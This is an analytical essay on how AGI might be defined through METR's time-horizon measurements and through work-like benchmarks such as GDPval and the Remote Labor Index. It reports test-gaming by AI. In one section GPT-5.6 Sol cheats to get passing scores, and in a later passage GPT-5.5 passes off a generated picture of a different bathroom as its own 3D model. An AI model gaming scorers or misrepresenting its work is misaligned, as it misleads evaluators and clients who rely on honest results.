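Gary Marcus thinks the whole approach is flawed because it measures a task's difficulty by the time people need. In one METR task, the programmer has to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the instructions run to 3,000 words and that experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. They presumably spent much of that time handling many rules correctly. Original research, such as Byrnes's work on lidar, can take as long and be hard in a quite different way. METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models.

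Horizons differ most between kinds of work. METR estimates that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a two-hour horizon in software would correspond to one to three minutes on a screen. METR's Thomas Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception. He also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

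A t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, and a task it fails counts as a failure even if the cause is simple, such as poor vision. A system with poor vision may still be good at reasoning, just as a blind person can be a brilliant lawyer, and it is reasonable to take that into account if the question is about intelligence in the abstract.

Chess shows that a horizon in one area can be a very misleading measure of general ability. Epoch AI describes an analysis by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu in which chess computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones would have horizons of decades. These figures rest on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, and nobody has measured how well people play when they have decades to think. But even if a 1990s computer had a horizon of several hours in chess, it clearly wasn't an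 AGI for tasks of that length.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, because a chess program could only play chess. The models METR tests can also write essays, answer medical questions and translate, so a long horizon in software is better evidence of general ability than a long horizon in chess was. However, in software, as in chess, a computer can often check the result. Kwa points out that developers can use any such task to train models, and that they do so extensively. Software may therefore be where today's models look most capable.

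Messiness also affects how often models succeed at tasks of the same length. Each extra messy feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what a task's length predicted. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, models had to work out a hidden function when every test of it was costly, and they often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. In other tasks, they guessed how a program worked before reading its documentation.

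Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose features they expected to be difficult for the models of the time, so the penalty may be smaller for later models. Success rates rose just as quickly on messier tasks, so a defender of task length can also argue that messiness only delays progress. But METR's tasks had an average of 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15, and nobody has shown that success rates rise as quickly on tasks that messy.

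Some long tasks are much easier than their length suggests. In April 2026, METR announced early results from a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which AI agents completed coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. At the time, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only about 12 hours on METR's main suite. Rebuilding an existing program takes a lot of work, but the original already shows what the new one should do.

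### Ho's ten-minute AGI

In 2025, when the best AI systems had a 50% horizon of about an hour, Anson Ho of Epoch AI discussed several of these problems in *Where is my ten minute AGI?* He asked why billions of people were still writing their own emails if AI could do most things that take people an hour. He thought some people were underusing AI, but that the main reasons were limits on what it could do.

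Ho gave the most weight to differences between kinds of work. By some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software makes up an even smaller share. A horizon measured on software may therefore be wrong for most of the economy. He also noted that the best agents at the time scored a little over 40% on OSWorld's short computer tasks, and he expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025. Agents reached that level some months late, on a revised version of the test, so gaps between kinds of work can close fairly quickly.

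AI can also do much better than its horizon suggests. Ho's example is finding information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR wouldn't count this as a long task because many people could each search part of the text. By the same rule, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This rule excludes tasks that are long only because there is a lot to get through, but it also means that a horizon doesn't measure one of AI's most useful strengths.

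Ho's next reason was reliability. Many real tasks require a success rate of 95% or more, and a one-hour horizon shrinks to less than a minute at 99%. He acknowledged that this figure was a naive extrapolation, that the right reliability level varies, and that people fail at long tasks too. But he thought many of the human failures in METR's data came from boredom or the way METR paid people, so they didn't excuse AI failures. His argument still holds without the 99% figure, because the horizon falls from an hour to 15 minutes at 80%, which already rules out a lot of work.

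His last reason was that real tasks come bundled with other tasks. Ho went through emails he had received over the previous year and asked what would stop AI from answering them:

- One was about a possible job, and AI didn't know whether he was interested or when he was free to talk.
- One followed up on a project, and AI didn't know what he and the sender had said about it.
- One asked for feedback on a piece of work, and AI lacked expertise in that particular topic.
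- One came from someone interested in Epoch AI's kind of research, and AI had little idea of what it's like to work there.

AI could write a fluent reply to any of these in seconds. Giving it access to Ho's calendar would be easy, but it would also need to know his preferences and what people had told him in person. Recording those conversations would raise privacy and security problems, and people would have to accept having much of their lives recorded. Ho thought similar obstacles existed throughout the economy, which is also why people can't automate everything by dividing it into one-second tasks.

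The email example shows a lack of context more than a lack of ability. A bright assistant who started work this morning couldn't answer most of these emails either. The assistant could answer them after a few weeks, but a system that can't learn on the job still couldn't. The people in METR's human baseline lack such context too, so a system might match them at all ten-minute tasks and still be no use for Ho's inbox. It would be a ten-minute AGI, but much less useful than people expected.

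### What METR concedes

Kwa agrees with much of this criticism. Nine months after the original paper, he wrote that people often overstate the precision of METR's measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. He says a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

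He also doubts that very long horizons have a clear meaning. Most projects that last for months require people to work together, but METR's tasks are self-contained. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to work for three years with no feedback. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so its data can't distinguish between these. Length also doesn't predict success on every set of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, for example, a job's price didn't predict whether models would succeed, and Kwa doesn't know why.

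Kwa still stands by the trend. METR's horizons span several orders of magnitude, so a twofold error in any one of them barely changes the estimated rate of improvement. Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because so many of its tasks are unrealistic. He is right that drawing conclusions about whole jobs from these tasks requires separate evidence. But models that went from two-second tasks to tasks of several hours in six years have gained some ability that matters for programming, even if programmers rarely meet tasks as tidy as METR's.

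### Running out of long tasks

To find the length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. If the invented firm removes the negotiation and the warehouse move from its list, the fitted 50% horizon rises from about 17 hours to about 31. The longest remaining task takes only 20 hours, so the new figure is an extrapolation beyond the data.

METR has a similar problem. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks in its suite that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but the suite still has none longer than 30 hours. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

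The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduced the estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the current suite. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them and thinks it may simply be very good at this type of problem. Even so, whether Opus 4.6 met a threshold of one eight-hour working day would depend on whether these five tasks were included.

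The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, and correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed.

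In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had too few long tasks to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

### How cheating changes the result

A month later, METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on some tasks, meaning that it tried to get a passing score in ways the task didn't allow. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

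| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is close to the estimate for Opus 4.6 and below the one for Mythos. But METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

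Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who has no use for a program that only appears to work. It is a worse way to measure ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming that it couldn't, but this also removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes mostly measures how good the model is at getting past the scoring program, which is a real and worrying ability but a different one from doing the task.

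With a threshold of one month, or 167 working hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail on the first two estimates and pass on the third. Anyone who defines AGI by task length therefore has to specify, before seeing the results, what counts as cheating and how to treat it.

### Newer tasks that require judgment

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research, and warn in their title that these are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment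 than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result would mean more alongside the success rate of capable people who had never worked at METR, since they might also struggle to guess what its researchers need. The second includes a human comparison, and since rating an argument doesn't take a person very long, it supports the view that task length alone is an incomplete measure.

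In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws a similar contrast using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the research tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. The data have their own selection problems, because staff choose which tasks to give to AI, but they come from work that somebody wanted done.

### What one horizon says about generality

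Suppose METR reports that a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. This is evidence that the system succeeds about half the time on self-contained, automatically scored software and research tasks that take a skilled newcomer 12 hours. It also supports comparisons with other systems tested on the same tasks, as long as the difference is large. A system with a 12-hour horizon is almost certainly more capable at this kind of work than one with a 12-minute horizon, but it may be no better than one with an 8-hour horizon.

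The figure is weaker evidence about other software work, where tasks are messier and depend more on context. It is a reason to run a test in law or accounting, but it can't replace one.

A short horizon can be more informative than a long one. Kwa and colleagues note that if an AGI could complete every task experts can, with at least a given success rate, its horizon at that rate would be infinite. A system whose horizon is no longer than ten minutes on a fair set of cognitive tasks is therefore not an AGI by this demanding definition, even if it writes code well. But a system with an infinite horizon on software tasks might still fail at all other tasks.

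To claim that a system is a t-AGI, someone would need to measure its horizon on many kinds of work and decide how much each kind counts. Suppose its horizons are 100 hours in software, 100 in mathematics, 10 in law, 5 in accounting and 2 in using a computer screen. If we ignore the difference between succeeding half the time and beating experts, the system is a 10-hour AGI, because it can handle tasks of up to 10 hours in most of these areas. If the tester splits software into three areas, each with a horizon of 100 hours, the same system can handle 100-hour tasks in four of seven areas and becomes a 100-hour AGI.

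## Which humans set the standard

A system with a 10-hour horizon can do tasks that take people 10 hours, but some people work much faster than others. A lawyer who has drafted a firm's contracts for years might finish one in three hours, while an outside specialist might need eight. Success rates also differ between people, so a claim that AI has reached "human level" means little unless it specifies which people the AI is being compared with.

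### Five meanings of "human level"

The phrase can refer to at least five standards:

| Standard | Who sets it | Could one person meet it in every field? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | The median person, without special training | Some people could |
| Typical professional | The median worker in each occupation | Hardly anyone |
| Top expert | Someone near the top of each field | No |
| Best person in each field | The world's leading translator, programmer and so on | No |
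| Organisation | People who divide up the work and check one another | No |

These standards differ widely even for simple work. Ordinary office workers translate the firm's product notice correctly 40% of the time, while specialists do so 96% of the time. Whether a system that succeeds 70% of the time is above human level depends on which group sets the standard. An organisation can also do better than any of its specialists. If a colleague reviews every supply contract and catches half of the bad drafts, the share of sound contracts rises from 95% to 97.5%.

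*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that people often slip from the first of these standards to the fourth without noticing. Requiring AGI to do anything a human can do means requiring Einstein's physics, since Einstein was human, even though it sounds like an ordinary human standard. Critics can then present AGI as a human-level milestone and call it distant because current models fail at things almost everyone fails at. People are the usual example of general intelligence, so a definition that nearly all of them fail seems to describe something else. The post proposes "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "superintelligence" for one that matches the smartest people at everything.

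The hypothetical firm's staff would fail a specialist standard. Its lawyer matches the specialists at drafting contracts, but she is presumably no better than an ordinary office worker at the other nine tasks, so she would meet the standard at only one. Her colleagues would do about as badly.

One commenter reversed the post's title, saying that a definition sucks if it includes most humans. The commenter argued that the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities most people lack, and that people who spent years reading about the dangers of AGI had such abilities in mind. The post's author replied that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence.

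A different reply is that laypeople have no meaningful performance on specialist tasks, which is why Ngo chose experts for t-AGI. Another commenter argued that most people don't know the rules of chess, but we would still expect an AGI to play a reasonable game, and so suggested comparing AI with the median human after one month of training. The author liked this idea but preferred "appropriate training", and would also give the AI training if it needed it, because no system could know an organisation's confidential procedures in advance.

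Training laypeople before testing them makes their performance measurable without excluding them from general intelligence. But the standard then depends on how much training counts as appropriate. A month might be enough for reconciling invoices. Surgery would take many years of training, and a median person who completed it would be a surgeon, so the standard would become the professional one.

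The exclusion argument is a good reason not to call a specialist standard "human-level", but a weaker reason not to use one. An employer compares AI with the person who would otherwise do the job, which for legal work means a lawyer rather than the median adult. The argument is stronger for someone interested in intelligence itself. People seem general because each of them could learn many different jobs, even though nobody has learned them all, and a test of existing skills doesn't measure that ability to learn.

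### Contractors and maintainers

Two equally skilled professionals can differ in how much context they have. Kwa and colleagues examined this using five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They split one issue in two because it described separate jobs. The repository's maintainers recorded how long each job took them. METR also has times for four of the jobs from outside contractors, and similar contractors' times set the lengths of most of its tasks that take a minute or more. Reviewers scored the solutions from 0 to 1, where 0.25 meant the code needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

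| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Change a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Half of the divided issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Kwa and colleagues then ran three AI models on the same work and found that contractors' times predicted the results reasonably well, while maintainers' times did not. We can check this by putting both sets of times into METR's curve. With β set to 1, the averages for the four jobs are:

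| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |

The scores include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates, and four jobs from one repository are very little evidence. But the maintainers' times are wrong by so much that the conclusion probably holds for this repository. It also fits METR's caution that a horizon describes what a newcomer to a project can do.

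The contractors' difficulties often came from not knowing the tools or the statistics. The models had that knowledge but struggled with the larger context of the code. In about 30 attempts, no model completed the comment-writing task, which a maintainer could do in five minutes.

If contractors generally take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a 2-hour horizon in contractor time is only about 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. A firm asking whether AI can replace its experienced staff should then use these shorter figures, while a firm that would otherwise hire a contractor can use METR's.

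However, the same ratio probably doesn't apply to long tasks. In all four jobs, the contractor took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, so the data fit a fixed amount of extra time for getting to know the code about as well as they fit a ratio. If the extra time is fixed, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 27 to 56 minutes, and on a month-long project the difference would hardly matter. In practice, the extra time probably grows with the project, since there is more to learn, but not necessarily in proportion.

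A second comparison by Kwa and colleagues supports the same conclusion. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, about eight times the typical value of about 4 minutes that METR used for that range. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, only about 10% more than METR's typical value of 120.

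A mismatch that shrinks as tasks get longer can change the apparent rate of progress as well as the horizons. With the SWE-bench estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the difference may arise because the estimates for easy issues make weaker models look worse than they are.

Context also affects who can judge the work. The maintainers' scores for solutions correlated with one another at 88% to 91%, while the contractors' correlations were only 50% to 60%. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to score an attempt, so for a job they could do themselves in five minutes, checking the AI's work would use up most of the time it saved.

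### How attempts become task lengths

METR turns its contractors' attempts into a single length for each task. The contractors averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think the contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter, but their lack of context makes tasks look longer. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

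Suppose three specialists try a new task at the invented firm. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight, and the third gives up after ten. METR would exclude the failed attempt and take the geometric mean of the other two times, giving a task length of four hours. The ordinary average would be five hours, or 25% more. METR's average times would rise by roughly the same percentage if it switched to ordinary averages. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts AI performance better.

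The failed attempt also suggests that the task can take more than ten hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can account for this. If a specialist is equally likely to finish in any given hour, the best estimate is the total time spent divided by the number of successes, or 20/2 = 10 hours. The same three attempts can therefore give a length of 4, 5 or 10 hours.

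In METR's data, only 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failed attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. METR also paid bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others, so someone who was stuck could often earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on.

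Leaving out failures is fair if the third specialist failed because they got bored, but not if the task needs a lucky guess, because an AI would need the same luck. In that case, the task would be harder than its 4-hour label suggests, and METR would give too little credit to a system that completed it. This bias is probably largest for long tasks, many of which people failed more than half the time.

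METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 10-minute task may therefore contain only a few minutes of the work it is meant to represent.

When METR has to estimate a task's length, the error can be large. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32. Most of METR's longer tasks rely on such estimates. When METR counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours long, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, so a few greatly overestimated tasks don't explain the long horizons.

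Errors in task lengths hardly affect the long-run trend. But Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates the length of its longer tasks, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

### Comparing AI with METR's baseliners

METR calls the people who attempt its tasks baseliners. Kwa and colleagues calculated the baseliners' time horizon in the same way as for AI. The baseliners' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on each task. Some AI models have much longer horizons, but this doesn't show that they beat people at long tasks.

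*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same data to define a human-relative horizon, which is the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the baseliners. At this length, the model's curve crosses the human one. With h and β as in METR's formula, the curves cross at a length t where:

log t = (β_AI log h_AI − β_human log h_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours in METR's original results, but it was more reliable than the human baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. The baseliners did better on longer tasks because their success rate fell more slowly as task length increased. The human-relative horizon, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the baseliners, doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

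Comparing a system's reliability with people's has an advantage over METR's usual measure. The baseliners' curve predicts that people would succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 7% of tasks that take 167 working hours. If people would fail that often, it is odd to require a "human-level" system to succeed half the time. The comparison with people is also closer to Ngo's definition of t-AGI.

One objection is that METR's baseliners were poorly motivated on long tasks. METR thinks the baseliners' 1.5-hour horizon is artificially low for this reason, so beating it may not mean much. The post acknowledges the problem and calculates what would happen if people were more reliable on 16-hour tasks. It fits a curve that accelerates until the horizon becomes infinite, when AI is more reliable than people at every task length. The table gives the resulting dates, along with human-relative horizons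 for two Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.6, and the 6 minutes for Opus 4.5, come from applying the post's formula to METR's results.

| Human success rate at 16 hours | Projected date for AI to exceed humans at every length | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (from METR's data) | 2 September 2026 | 444 billion minutes | Effectively unlimited |
| 50% (assumed) | 28 December 2026 | 36 minutes | About 7.6 hours |
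| 80% (assumed) | 16 April 2027 | About 6 minutes | About 26 minutes |

The September date has passed, and the crossing had effectively happened before then when measured against METR's actual baseliners. Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warns against taking this number seriously. At that length, the curves predict that people and the model would each succeed about once in 200,000 attempts, so the comparison is meaningless.

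The crossing doesn't show that AI now beats well-motivated engineers, and the post doesn't claim it does. If humans succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes, slightly less than the 39 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The projected dates for crossing these stronger baselines are still in the future. METR's tasks may not be able to confirm those crossings anyway, since METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

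The measure can also wrongly make a system look less human-level when it makes fewer mistakes on easy tasks. Opus 4.5 has a long human-relative horizon mostly because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and one commenter suspected that this reflected surprisingly poor results on some shorter tasks. METR's experiment with Opus 4.6, which counted its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, supports this suspicion. The better results make the model's success curve steeper, so it crosses the human curve sooner, and the human-relative horizon falls from effectively unlimited to about 100 hours.

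The method of extrapolation also matters a lot. Extending the trend in the steepness of AI's curves, rather than in the horizons themselves, puts the crossing with METR's baseliners in about 2029, although according to the post this is less reliable because that trend is noisy. The figures are out of date, because METR later raised its estimates of the 50% horizon by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5 when it enlarged its task suite. Better human data would help most, especially from people with a good reason to finish tasks that take 16 hours or more.

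### Would AGI have an infinite horizon?

Kwa and colleagues attribute an infinite horizon to an AGI on the assumption that it succeeds at least half the time on every task that experts can complete. Its success rate would then stay at or above 50% at every task length. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so if anyone builds such a system, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential.

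The conclusion follows from the assumption, but a system could match people without succeeding at least 50% of the time on every task, because human success also falls with task length. A system exactly as reliable as METR's baseliners at every length would have a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, which GPT-5 has already exceeded. More motivated people would do better, but nobody has shown that they would succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length.

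METR measures a task's length only from successful attempts, so the length doesn't reflect how many people failed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, so METR's method would count it as a seven-year task, even though many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI that failed to prove an equally difficult conjecture wouldn't be failing at something mathematicians can reliably do in seven years. An AI that completed half of all such tasks would probably be better than any human mathematician, even if its time horizon was finite.

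Whether time horizons could become infinite also depends on why AI fails at long tasks. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes between difficulty and random error. If AI fails because long tasks contain steps it isn't clever enough to find, a sufficiently capable system could find them all, and its success rate might stay above 50% at every length. If AI fails because it occasionally makes a mistake it can't recover from, the chance of failure always grows with the number of steps.

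Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.999^t, which drops to 50% at about 693 hours. If developers reduce the risk tenfold, this 50% horizon rises to about 6,931 hours. The horizon keeps growing as the risk falls, but it becomes infinite only if the risk reaches zero.

METR's tasks don't separate the effects of length and difficulty. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes people three seconds, while making a trading program 30 times faster takes them eight hours and is also harder. A defender of the infinite horizon could add that long tasks are more likely to contain ambiguities or bugs, which lower success rates however capable the system is. Removing these flaws would raise measured horizons, but the system would still make mistakes of its own.

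The argument therefore works for some definitions of a horizon and not for others:

| Definition of the horizon | Would an AGI's horizon be infinite? |
|---|---|
| The longest time t for which a system is a t-AGI | Yes, if AGI means beating most experts on most tasks at every length |
| The length up to which a system is more reliable than a given group of people | Yes, if AGI means being more reliable than them at every length, even where both usually fail |
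| The length at which a system's success rate falls to 50% | Only if its success rate never falls to 50%, which matching people doesn't require |

Even where the argument holds, it isn't evidence that AGI will come soon. Someone who already expects AGI by a certain date has to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially before then. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming can accept the whole argument and conclude that the horizon will stay finite.

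## Does passing work-like tests mean doing the work?

A definition of AGI based on economic value, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, requires evidence about paid work. Researchers have built several tests from such work, but the scores are hard to reconcile. In February 2026, the best AI system matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on one test, GDPval. On another, the Remote Labor Index, the best system completed only 4% of projects to a professional standard.

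### How GDPval judges parity

OpenAI designed *GDPval* to cover a wide range of the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations with large wage bills and mostly digital work, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

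Experts in the same occupation then rank two or more deliverables for each request, without being told which came from AI. They could sometimes guess, because Grok's work occasionally included its name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes. A system reaches parity when the experts prefer its work about as often as the professional's.

Ties make this slightly ambiguous, because a system that tied half its comparisons and lost the rest would score 50% for wins and ties without ever beating the professional. The best system in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had 60% wins and 14% ties, which is better than parity even if a tie counts as half a win.

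Later results mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 in summer 2026, over 100 points higher than Claude Fable 5's. But according to Brand and Burnham, the AI judge in this version compares models only with one another, so the ratings don't show how far ahead of professionals the models are.

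A system at parity can still produce work that nobody should use. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, and about 3% catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. If GPT-5.2 Pro's losses were similar, about one in 130 of all its deliverables would be catastrophic. The experts also thought GPT-5's work was better in 23% of its losses, which is consistent with Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

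### Real projects from Upwork

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses work that clients had already bought. The researchers paid freelancers, most of them on the platform Upwork, for samples of past projects. The final set has 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. One project is a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds, and another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". On average, a project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but half cost $200 or less.

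Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the original study, but almost all projects failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

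The best score has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which ranks Claude Opus 5.5 second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41% by about six percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain Fable 5.2's lead.

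Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first systems tested had one hour per project and little professional software. By July 2026, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 applications and a second AI agent that criticised their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models probably also account for much of the improvement, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 in that round, though it had a larger budget to cover its higher prices.

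The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture of a different bathroom. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI systems are still bad at operating the software needed to do that.

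### Why pay is a poor guide to difficulty

SWE-Lancer covers only software. OpenAI's researchers built it from over 1,400 programming tasks on Upwork, worth more than $1 million in real payments (*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). For some tasks, the model writes code that has to pass tests experienced engineers verified three times. For others, it chooses between technical proposals and has to match the original manager's choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, and the tasks it passed were worth about $403,000 in total. These scores date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

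METR's Thomas Kwa was puzzled that models' success on SWE-Lancer tasks was unrelated to the tasks' price, because price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need. But clients also pay more for urgent work and scarce skills, which don't necessarily make a job harder for AI.

Pay can still show how much a piece of work matters to a buyer, as an economic definition requires, but it can't show the order in which AI will learn to do things. If AI completes most $100 jobs, we can't infer whether it will complete the $1,000 jobs soon or only years later. If price and success are unrelated, a system that completes 40% of tasks will tend to earn about 40% of their total pay, so weighting by pay won't change the result much. The two percentages did differ for the first systems on the Remote Labor Index. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value,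 although this was just six projects.

The time a task takes people isn't a reliable guide to how hard it is for AI either. On GDPval, AI did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates didn't fall as jobs took people longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. Length may predict difficulty better among similar tasks. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index includes logos, building plans and sound effects.

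### Why the scores differ so much

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both sample paid digital work but filter it differently. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can look at or listen to in a web viewer. This excludes back-end programming, for example, and favours multimedia work, which is harder for models than text. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing text and office documents.

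A third test casts doubt on the idea that the Remote Labor Index has lower scores because its projects are longer. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts only about two hours. In February 2026, the best system scored 30% on it, far below the 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. Brand and Burnham point out that Mercor's reviewers deliberately made tasks harder for AI and surrounded the relevant files with irrelevant ones, while GDPval provides only what the system needs.

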